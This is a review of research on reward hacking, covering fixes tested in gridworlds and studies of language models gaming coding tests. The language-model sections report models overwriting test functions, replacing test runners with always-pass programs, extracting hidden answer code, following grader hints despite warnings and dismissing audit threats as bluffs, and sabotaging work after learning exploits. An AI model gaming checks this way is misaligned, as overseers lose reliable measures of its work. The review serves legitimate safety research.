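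Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 4, 3, 2 and 1 against a partner that always cooperates, and the designer will tolerate defection in at most 5% of rounds. Defecting gains the agent 1 per round, so it always defects if a fixed fine is below 1 and never defects if the fine is above 1. If the 5% limit is instead imposed as a constraint, the penalty λ moves towards 1, where the agent is indifferent and can defect in exactly 5% of rounds. If T later rises to 6, defecting gains 3, so a fixed fine of 2 no longer works, but λ rises to about 3 (own arithmetic). Altmann and colleagues saw fixed incentives fail in this way when payoffs grew.

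The constraint limits the average cost, so single episodes can exceed it. Osei's lower bound for every episode needs the stricter hard cap.

A constraint saves the designer from guessing the size of the penalty, but the designer must still decide what counts as a cost. Raising λ therefore has no more effect on empty boxes than raising the fine did.

### Learning the correction from preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that does not require the designer to say what is wrong. It keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g, which depends on the state, the action and the next state:

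corrected reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward and records episodes from that agent and from a reference policy, such as an older controller. A judge picks the better episode in each pair, and the method fits g, a neural network, to all the choices so far. The fit assumes that a judge prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

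1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the true returns of the two episodes. If episode 1 is better by 2, the judge picks it 88% of the time.

When the written reward ranks a pair of episodes wrongly, the correction g could either raise the reward of the better episode or lower that of the worse one. The method favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. It also discourages changes to episodes that the written reward already ranks correctly.

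In the trading example, the proxy reward is 4 for an empty box, 3 for cooperating and 2 for open defection. If the reference policy cooperates, judges prefer its episodes, and the correction pushes the reward for an empty box below 3. A reference policy that always defects openly can also help. Both kinds of defection have a joint payoff of 5, so the judges' choices split evenly, and the correction moves the rewards of 4 and 2 toward each other. It mostly lowers the higher reward, so the two meet at about 2.7, and cooperating then has the highest reward (own derivation). This fits the finding that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the more sensible ones.

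The researchers tested the method on simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and the tomato gridworld. They compared it with methods that learn a reward from scratch and with other ways of correcting the proxy. Over nine runs per method, the repaired reward did significantly better than every alternative at some point in every task except traffic. No alternative did significantly better than the repaired reward after the judging began.

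In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, and the proxy also rewards standing in the cell that makes all the tomatoes look watered. One method that learned a reward from scratch was trained on 1,800 comparisons, in which the episode with more tomato visits was usually preferred. The learned reward counted every visit, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. The repaired reward avoided this mistake, probably because the proxy already rewarded watering correctly and needed a correction only for the deceptive cell (own inference).

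Comparing the agent with a reference policy was essential. Another method also learned a correction, but compared only the agent's own episodes with each other. Its agent kept heading for the deceptive cell, and the better episodes were those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

No people took part in the experiments, which is an important weakness in the evidence. A program generated the choices from the true reward, so the simulated judges could always see the fault. The method also needed 361 comparisons per round in the tomato task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Performance fell in the tomato task when the researchers made the choices twice as noisy.

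The repair can also stop too early. Once the agent does better than the reference policy and the corrected reward ranks it higher too, the comparisons prompt no further changes, even if a third behaviour would be better still. The researchers prove that, with error-free judgments and some further assumptions, the agent ends up at least as good as the reference policy, which is a weak guarantee if that policy is random. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when they trained a new agent on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair. In the tomato task, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance when they replaced the written reward with a random one, so it is better suited to correcting a partly right reward than to building one from nothing.

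### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, leaves the written reward alone and makes the agent wary of actions whose value is uncertain. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the reward. It then chooses actions by the score

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

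where μ is the average of the five estimates, σ_m measures how much they disagree, and σ_h measures how much the annotators disagree. With the settings in the experiments, the denominator is simply 1 + σ_m + σ_h. In the trading example, an empty box worth 4 then scores less than certain cooperation worth 3 if the two disagreements add up to more than 1/3 (own arithmetic).

The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or the annotators disagree most. This assumption fails if they all share the same error. For example, annotators who all judge a delivery by its shipping label will agree on the wrong reward when the box is empty.

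In a 6×6 gridworld with a goal worth 10 and a deceptive trap worth 4 per visit, an ordinary Q-learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode, while the cautious agent hardly visited it. The cautious agent made about 4 visits without the annotators and about 9 without the disagreement between its own estimates.

However, the experiment relied on the assumption that an annotator's ratings vary more where the reward is faulty. The third annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The results show that the agent can use such a signal, but not that real annotators would provide one.

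It is also unclear whether the cautious agent completed its task. Singha reports a true return of −4.0, which is exactly the total for 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. But the return under the written reward was 9.1, which would fit an agent that walked straight to the goal (own arithmetic).

The formula also has a problem when values are negative, as they often are in environments with fines, because dividing a negative number by a larger denominator brings it closer to zero. An action worth −3 with a combined disagreement of 1 scores −1.5, which beats an action worth −2 with no disagreement. The agent would then favor uncertain actions (own derivation). Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

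### Treating the written reward as evidence

An earlier proposal changes how the agent interprets the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in that environment:

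P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The written reward produces some behaviour in training, and the true return in training is the return of that behaviour under the true reward. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The agent starts with a prior over possible true rewards and updates it with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the training environment allowed only honest delivery and open defection, and the designer had to choose between a reward that makes the agent deliver and one that makes it defect, and chose the first. If delivering is truly better by 1 and β is 2, the designer would make that choice with 88% probability. The agent can therefore assign a fairly high probability to the designer preferring delivery to defection.

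The agent cannot infer the value of an empty box from the written reward, however, because there were no empty boxes in training. The designer would have had the same reasons to write this reward whether an empty box is truly worth 4 or 2. If both values are equally likely, an empty box is worth 3 on average, the same as delivering. A risk-averse agent that compares the worst cases will deliver, because an empty box might be worth only 2 (own example).

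Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it where there is no lava. In a new environment with lava, a robot that maximises the reward as written drives through the lava. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants goes around it, because the reward gives no information about lava.

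In another version, two sensors that always agreed in training disagree in the new environment. One sensor reads some cells as the target, and the other reads them as grass. The literal robot relies on the sensor named in the reward and drives to those cells, while the cautious one goes to a target on which both sensors agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally, including in some versions where the designer had never built a lava detector and the robot had to work from raw observations.

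The approach requires a lot of background knowledge. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, lists three requirements: the training environment, the set of rewards the designer could have written, and a model of how the agent behaves under each. The agent also needs a prior over the true rewards.

Above all, the written reward must have worked reasonably well in training, which it did not in the cleaning gridworld. An agent that assumed the designer had chosen the sensor reward for its good results would see that this reward leads to covered dirt and take that as evidence that covering dirt is acceptable (own inference).

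### Which repairs need prior knowledge of the fault

The cleaning gridworld is useful for comparing the repairs because its fault is present during training and a judge might miss it. The table lists what I infer each repair would need there.

| Repair | What it needs | Would it stop the agent covering dirt? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, hard cap or constraint | A list of the gaming events | Yes, but not hiding dirt in a way missing from the list |
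| Correction from preferences | Judges who recognise bad results, and a partly right reward | Only if the judges look under the rugs |
| Discounting for uncertainty | Disagreement wherever the reward is wrong | Only if the annotators or the value estimates keep disagreeing about covered cells |
| Inverse reward design | A training environment in which the reward worked | No, because the reward already failed in training |

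The critics are right about penalties, caps and constraints, because these are the only repairs that need a description of the fault in advance. They are still useful when the list of possible exploits is short and complete, as it was in Osei's grid.

Preference-based repair has the best evidence of correcting a fault that nobody has described. It is still a patch, because the agent must first show the fault to a judge who can recognise it. Inverse reward design can prevent a mistake the agent has never made, but only where the new environment differs from the one where the reward worked. Designers who expect new situations therefore have a reason to use it, but if the agent already misbehaves in training, preference-based repair is a better place to start.

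## Whether findings from small environments hold for language models

A tabular Q-learner starts with no knowledge, and each update changes one entry in its table. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before this training starts, and it uses the same weights in every situation, so rewarding one action can change what it does in others. Designers also rarely know the optimal policy for a language model, because nobody can list everything it might write.

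Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that the same mechanism, optimising an imperfect proxy for the goal, operates in gridworlds and commercial systems, and that small environments let researchers study it with few resources. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead calls the risks in large models "qualitatively new", partly because these models can reason about how someone will evaluate them. *Physics of RL* points out that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, in the extreme case by memorising a look-up table of good actions. A Q-table is such a look-up table, so experiments with tabular agents cannot show what an agent does once it has a concept of reward.

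### Moral rewards for a small language model

The most direct test repeats the moral-reward experiments with a language model as the player. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They showed the model the payoffs and both players' last moves, then asked it which action would earn the most points. They called cooperation "action1" and defection "action2" so that the model could not simply recall text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data.

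The model trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes against either tit-for-tat or another learning model. Any answer other than the two action names earned a reward of −6. For each reward, the table compares the best action for the current round, calculated for this report, with what the model learned against tit-for-tat over five runs.

| Reward | Best after partner cooperated | Best after partner defected | Learned behaviour |
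|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Defect | Defect | Defected |
| Fine of 3 for defecting on a partner who has just cooperated | Cooperate | Either | Almost never broke the norm, and mostly cooperated |
| Own payoffs plus the same fine | Cooperate | Defect | Avoided breaking the norm, and cooperated about half the time |
| Joint payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate | Mutual cooperation |

The rewards predict the behaviour well, including the result in the third row. Greed and fear are both 1 in this game, so the fine of 3 for defecting outweighs them, but it applies only after the partner has cooperated. The best single-round policy is therefore to copy the partner's last move. Two players who copy each other keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, keep defecting after mutual defection, and otherwise take turns defecting. Because each episode started from a random pair of previous moves, they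 cooperate half the time on average (own derivation).

The prediction works only if the designer ignores later rounds. According to the theory of repeated games, cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat with these payoffs once gamma exceeds 1/3, yet the model trained on its own payoffs learned to defect. Tennant and colleagues describe this as a classic Nash equilibrium, which would be correct only for an agent that gives later rounds little weight. A likely explanation is that their training software treats each answer as a complete episode, so the lower reward in the next round never counts against the defection that caused it (own inference).

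Training two models against each other gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the joint payoff and the combined reward. The researchers also trained models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched them to the fine or the joint payoff for another 500. After the switch, the models partly unlearned defection. They cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward from the start, but played much like them in later tests.

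### What the model carried into other games

A Q-table for one game contains no information about any other, so the question of transfer arises only for agents that generalise. Tennant and colleagues tested their language models in the original game and four others, with a partner that moved at random and the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". Models trained on the fine alone almost never defected on a cooperator in any of the five games.

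The joint-payoff models transferred less well. They cooperated almost every time, including in a game where each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and 0 if they choose differently. Against a random partner, cooperating in that game gives an average joint payoff of 1 and defecting gives 4 (own arithmetic). The models' reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, but they learned to cooperate, which had produced the highest sum in the only game they trained on.

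Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned the names and positions of actions instead of a norm. When the researchers kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked highly moral and the moral ones looked worse, because each kept choosing its usual word. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish models cooperated more than the moral ones. The new names kept the old order, with the lower number meaning cooperation, so the order may also have contributed to the successful transfer.

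When the prompt replaced the payoff table with a story about cleaning a shared flat, the models' choices moved closer to random but still leaned the way they had been trained. This is weak evidence of a general disposition. The results also can't be usefully compared with simply telling the model to be moral, because without fine-tuning Gemma hardly ever gave a permitted answer, even when the prompt described the moral value.

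*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* therefore supports the claim that hand-set rewards can produce a chosen pattern of cooperation in a language model. It provides much weaker evidence that these rewards teach the model the norm behind the pattern. Designers can inspect the reward, as defenders of hand-set rewards promise, but they cannot tell from it which of several rules the model has learned.

Rewards also shape what language models learn in richer social settings. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players discuss and vote while some hide their roles. The models became better at inferring roles and predicting other players' decisions. They learned to change those decisions when the reward explicitly measured such changes.

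### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of the gridworlds built by Leike and colleagues. They first tested four models without any training on the task, each for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal or the rewards. The table gives some of the average scores, where "observed" is the proxy reward and "hidden" is the true reward.

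| Environment | Model | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

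In the absent-supervisor task, a short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. Because they incurred the penalty even under supervision, they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence, although Çağatan and Zhao call the behavior specification gaming. The prompt never mentioned a penalty, so the models may have had no indication that the tile was a problem.

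High hidden scores can be just as misleading. In the interruption task, a tile marked "I" may switch the agent off, and a safe agent should not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the "I" for an item to collect and walked onto it.

Telling a model the goal helped only partly. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1 without instructions and 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before each move, scored 48.4 without that instruction. Prior knowledge can therefore help the designer, because a model can sometimes guess the purpose of a race track even when the reward is poorly specified.

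### Training on the gridworld rewards

These tests involved no learning from the gridworld rewards, so Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the environments. They used GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, all four models scored close to the minimum in all four environments and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores.

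Training produced a gap between observed reward and hidden score in the absent-supervisor task and the boat race. In the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0 by moving back and forth over one arrow. In the absent-supervisor task, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its runs in both environments ended before training had fully converged.

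Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to poor exploration, arguing that the models know enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and never try the safe one. They tried four fixes without success: rewards for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied output.

A simpler explanation for both failures is the rewards themselves. As Leike and colleagues noted, going back and forth in the boat race earns as much as racing, here up to 25 over 50 steps, so a model that discovered racing would gain almost nothing by switching. In the absent-supervisor task, the short path earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away. More exploration would not correct either reward (own derivation).

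Poor exploration better explains the results in a third environment, where the agent has to cross an island without falling into the water and the observed and hidden scores are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because a quick drowning incurs fewer step penalties than wandering. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored close to the maximum of about 45, but the other runs did not.

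The gridworld findings on faulty rewards thus carried over to language models, as did Jueng's distinction between a misspecified reward and a failure to explore. All model sizes learned to do well in the fourth environment, where lava moves between training and testing and the observed reward matches what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether any of the trained behaviour appears when the same models write code or use tools.

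### How easily training finds an exploit

A faulty reward affects behaviour only if the model finds the fault. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, tried to get models to find such faults using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit that could fool the program checking the answers. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many versions of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the small increase in apparent exploits came from genuine but incorrect solutions that a weak checker had accepted.

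*Steering RL Training* reports the opposite result with an even smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-4B. Each answer had to pass a test function, which the model could overwrite with its own. Before training, it did so or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 80 to 100 training steps, it had learned the exploit in every run, and the trained models used it to get wrong answers accepted about 79% of the time.

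The number of exploits probably explains much of the difference. With 256 answers per training step, a rate of 0.09% means the model overwrites a test about once every four or five steps. The same trick works on every problem, so each success makes the next one more likely (this report's own arithmetic and inference). With EleutherAI's 26 exploits, the model had to learn that looking for a weakness is worthwhile in general.

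EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models are slow to learn this general habit, and a second experiment supports the idea. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%, which suggests that the models differed in their tendency to exploit more than in their ability.

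Models can also learn an exploit from earlier training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used a small environment that separates passing the tests from solving the mathematical problem. Hacking in 1% of the examples used for fine-tuning was enough for models to learn to hack, and subsequent reinforcement learning amplified this behavior and spread it to other kinds of task.

Events during a task may also affect whether a model cheats. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that strengthens as a model's failures accumulate. They found that it also rises in the turns before a model cheats on a hard or impossible coding problem. Weakening the pattern moderately reduced cheating in a Qwen model, but in GPT-OSS 20B the pattern did not distinguish cheating from honest failure.

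These results fit the claim that the learning process matters as much as the rewards. Learning in a small environment starts from a table of values that the designer can set to zero, while a language model starts with what it learned from its training text. The effect of that text on which exploits the model will try is much harder to predict.

### Penalties with an accurate detector

The fix that worked in Osei's cleaning gridworld also worked on this coding exploit. *Steering RL Training* subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer whenever a detector found that the model had hacked the test. With a perfect detector, the hacking rate stayed at about 0%, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Under this penalty, a hacked answer earns no more than a wrong one, so the corrected reward equals the true reward, as it does in Osei's gridworld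 with a penalty of 1 per gaming event (own derivation).

The project also tried leaving hacked answers out of training instead of penalising them. Hacking then rose slightly, to 0.9%. Correct answers that also overwrote the test function stayed in the training data, so the model still received reward for part of the exploit.

Less accurate detectors gave uneven results. When the researchers made the detector wrong 10% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A detector that read the model's internal activity was only 80% accurate during training, yet the model did not learn to hack in any run under its penalty. Accuracy alone evidently does not determine whether a penalty works, and three runs per setting are too few to show what does. The perfect detector depended on a full set of tests that the model could not alter. Like Osei's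 penalty, it required the designer to know the exploit in advance.

### Hints about the reward

A tabular agent learns about its reward only by receiving it, but a language model can also read about it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses this difference to test whether a model follows the user's instruction or a hint about how its answer will be scored. In one version, the user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, so a model that answers 4 has followed the hint.

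The researchers compared checkpoints, or saved versions, of an early form of OpenAI's o3 from different points in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, not safety. The later checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the earlier one or the released version of o3.

Several variations make it unlikely that the model simply used any conspicuous hint:

- The model followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" more often as training continued, but did not follow them when the label was "cost" or "loss".
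- It still followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in a deliberately obscure programming language, which the model had to decode by reasoning.
- It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it.
- Warnings of an audit or a human review did not eliminate the behaviour. In some cases, the model reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

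A prompt with contradictory signals is an odd test because the model has to guess which signal the developers mean. *Steering RL Training* avoids hints for this reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by changing what the model believes before it sees the task.

The researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points.

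Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3. The gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. In two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one, the model was asked to promise not to use a restricted tool and was then given a task that required it.

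Two copies of a language model with the same reward history behave differently because they have read different descriptions of the grader. This is the clearest example of something that small environments leave out. Even a designer who could solve the environment could not predict the policy from the reward function alone.

The reason for the behaviour is uncertain. A model might value a high score for its own sake or seek one to achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. One of the researchers behind the toy environment writes that they cannot tell which applies to this model. The measurements come from one company's training run, so they do not show how common the trend is.

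### Whether a rewarded exploit stays local

If an agent with a Q-table learns to exploit one state, its entries for unrelated states do not change. Researchers at Anthropic reported much wider effects in a language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments that the company used for its own products. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the study in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to hack these environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

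Other researchers could not inspect Anthropic's model or its environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems that allowed three exploits. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In another, the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about the exploits.

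Most models learned to hack, but the wider effects were inconsistent. Among models that learned of the exploits only through documents, the highest average misbehaviour score across six tests was 12.8%. That model misbehaved in 65% of cases when tested on whether it would frame a colleague. Without this test, its average would be about 2.4% (own arithmetic).

The documents may also have caused some of the effect, because two of the four models had significantly higher misbehaviour scores after being given the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues note that the Anthropic study found no such increase.

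Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and the descriptions of exploits. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a more varied set of coding environments with many different weaknesses. Both models still learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some problems it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

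The cheating carried over only partly to new environments, including a chess task. Models often gave up when their first idea failed, rather than looking for another weakness. Scores on the six tests from the Anthropic study were close to zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

The two models can become broadly misaligned in other circumstances, as they did when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behaviour. They suggest that documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see the hacking as the trait of a malicious character, while varied training without documents teaches a collection of separate tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too weak.

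Anthropic's researchers found that they could prevent the wider misbehaviour by changing the training prompt to present the exploit as acceptable. The exploit earns the same reward under either prompt, but the model generalises from it differently. This effect has no counterpart in a Q-table, and none of the small-environment theories would have predicted it. *Steering RL Training* found that such prompts gave only modest and variable protection against learning the exploit itself.

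IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a narrower kind of spread. Models learned exploits in four small games, including one where they graded their own answers and were occasionally audited. Learning one exploit generally helped them find others, and a second model cheated more after being trained on a cheating model's answers. IBM's account gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

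The studies show that a rewarded exploit often spreads to similar tasks in language models. Whether it causes wider misbehaviour depends on the model and on the text about the exploit that it has been given. A designer cannot assume that an exploit will stay contained, as it is guaranteed to in a Q-table, but a faulty coding reward does not reliably make a model malicious.

### Cheating in a model from June 2026

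The problem persists in more capable models. METR (2026), which independently tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

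The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. The first has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the last is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure.

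The gap between the first and last rows resembles the gap between a true reward and a proxy, since someone who looked only at passed tests would see the larger number. METR observed a finished model, not its training, so its results show that exploitation persists in a strong model but not which training rewards, if any, caused it. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

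### Predictions still to test on language models

Much of the exact theory of small environments has had no comparable test in language models. In theory, the combined reward in the Gemma experiments should switch from favouring defection to favouring cooperation with cooperators when the fine passes 1 (own arithmetic). Tennant and colleagues report results only for a fine of 3, well above that threshold. Repeating their training with fines of 0.5 and 1.5 would show whether a language model's behaviour changes as sharply at the threshold as predicted.

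Gemma's training also leaves the effect of the discount factor untested, because it apparently gave no weight to the next round. An experiment that credited each move with the rewards of later rounds could test whether a selfish language model learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat once the discount factor exceeds 1/3.

The language-model studies of moral rewards also leave out equality, guilt and envy, and populations in which agents choose their partners. With simpler agents, those conditions produced some of the most surprising results, such as norm-following agents that preferred partners who exploited them. A language model might avoid such partners because of what it learned about exploitation in pretraining, or it might learn the same preference from the same reward.
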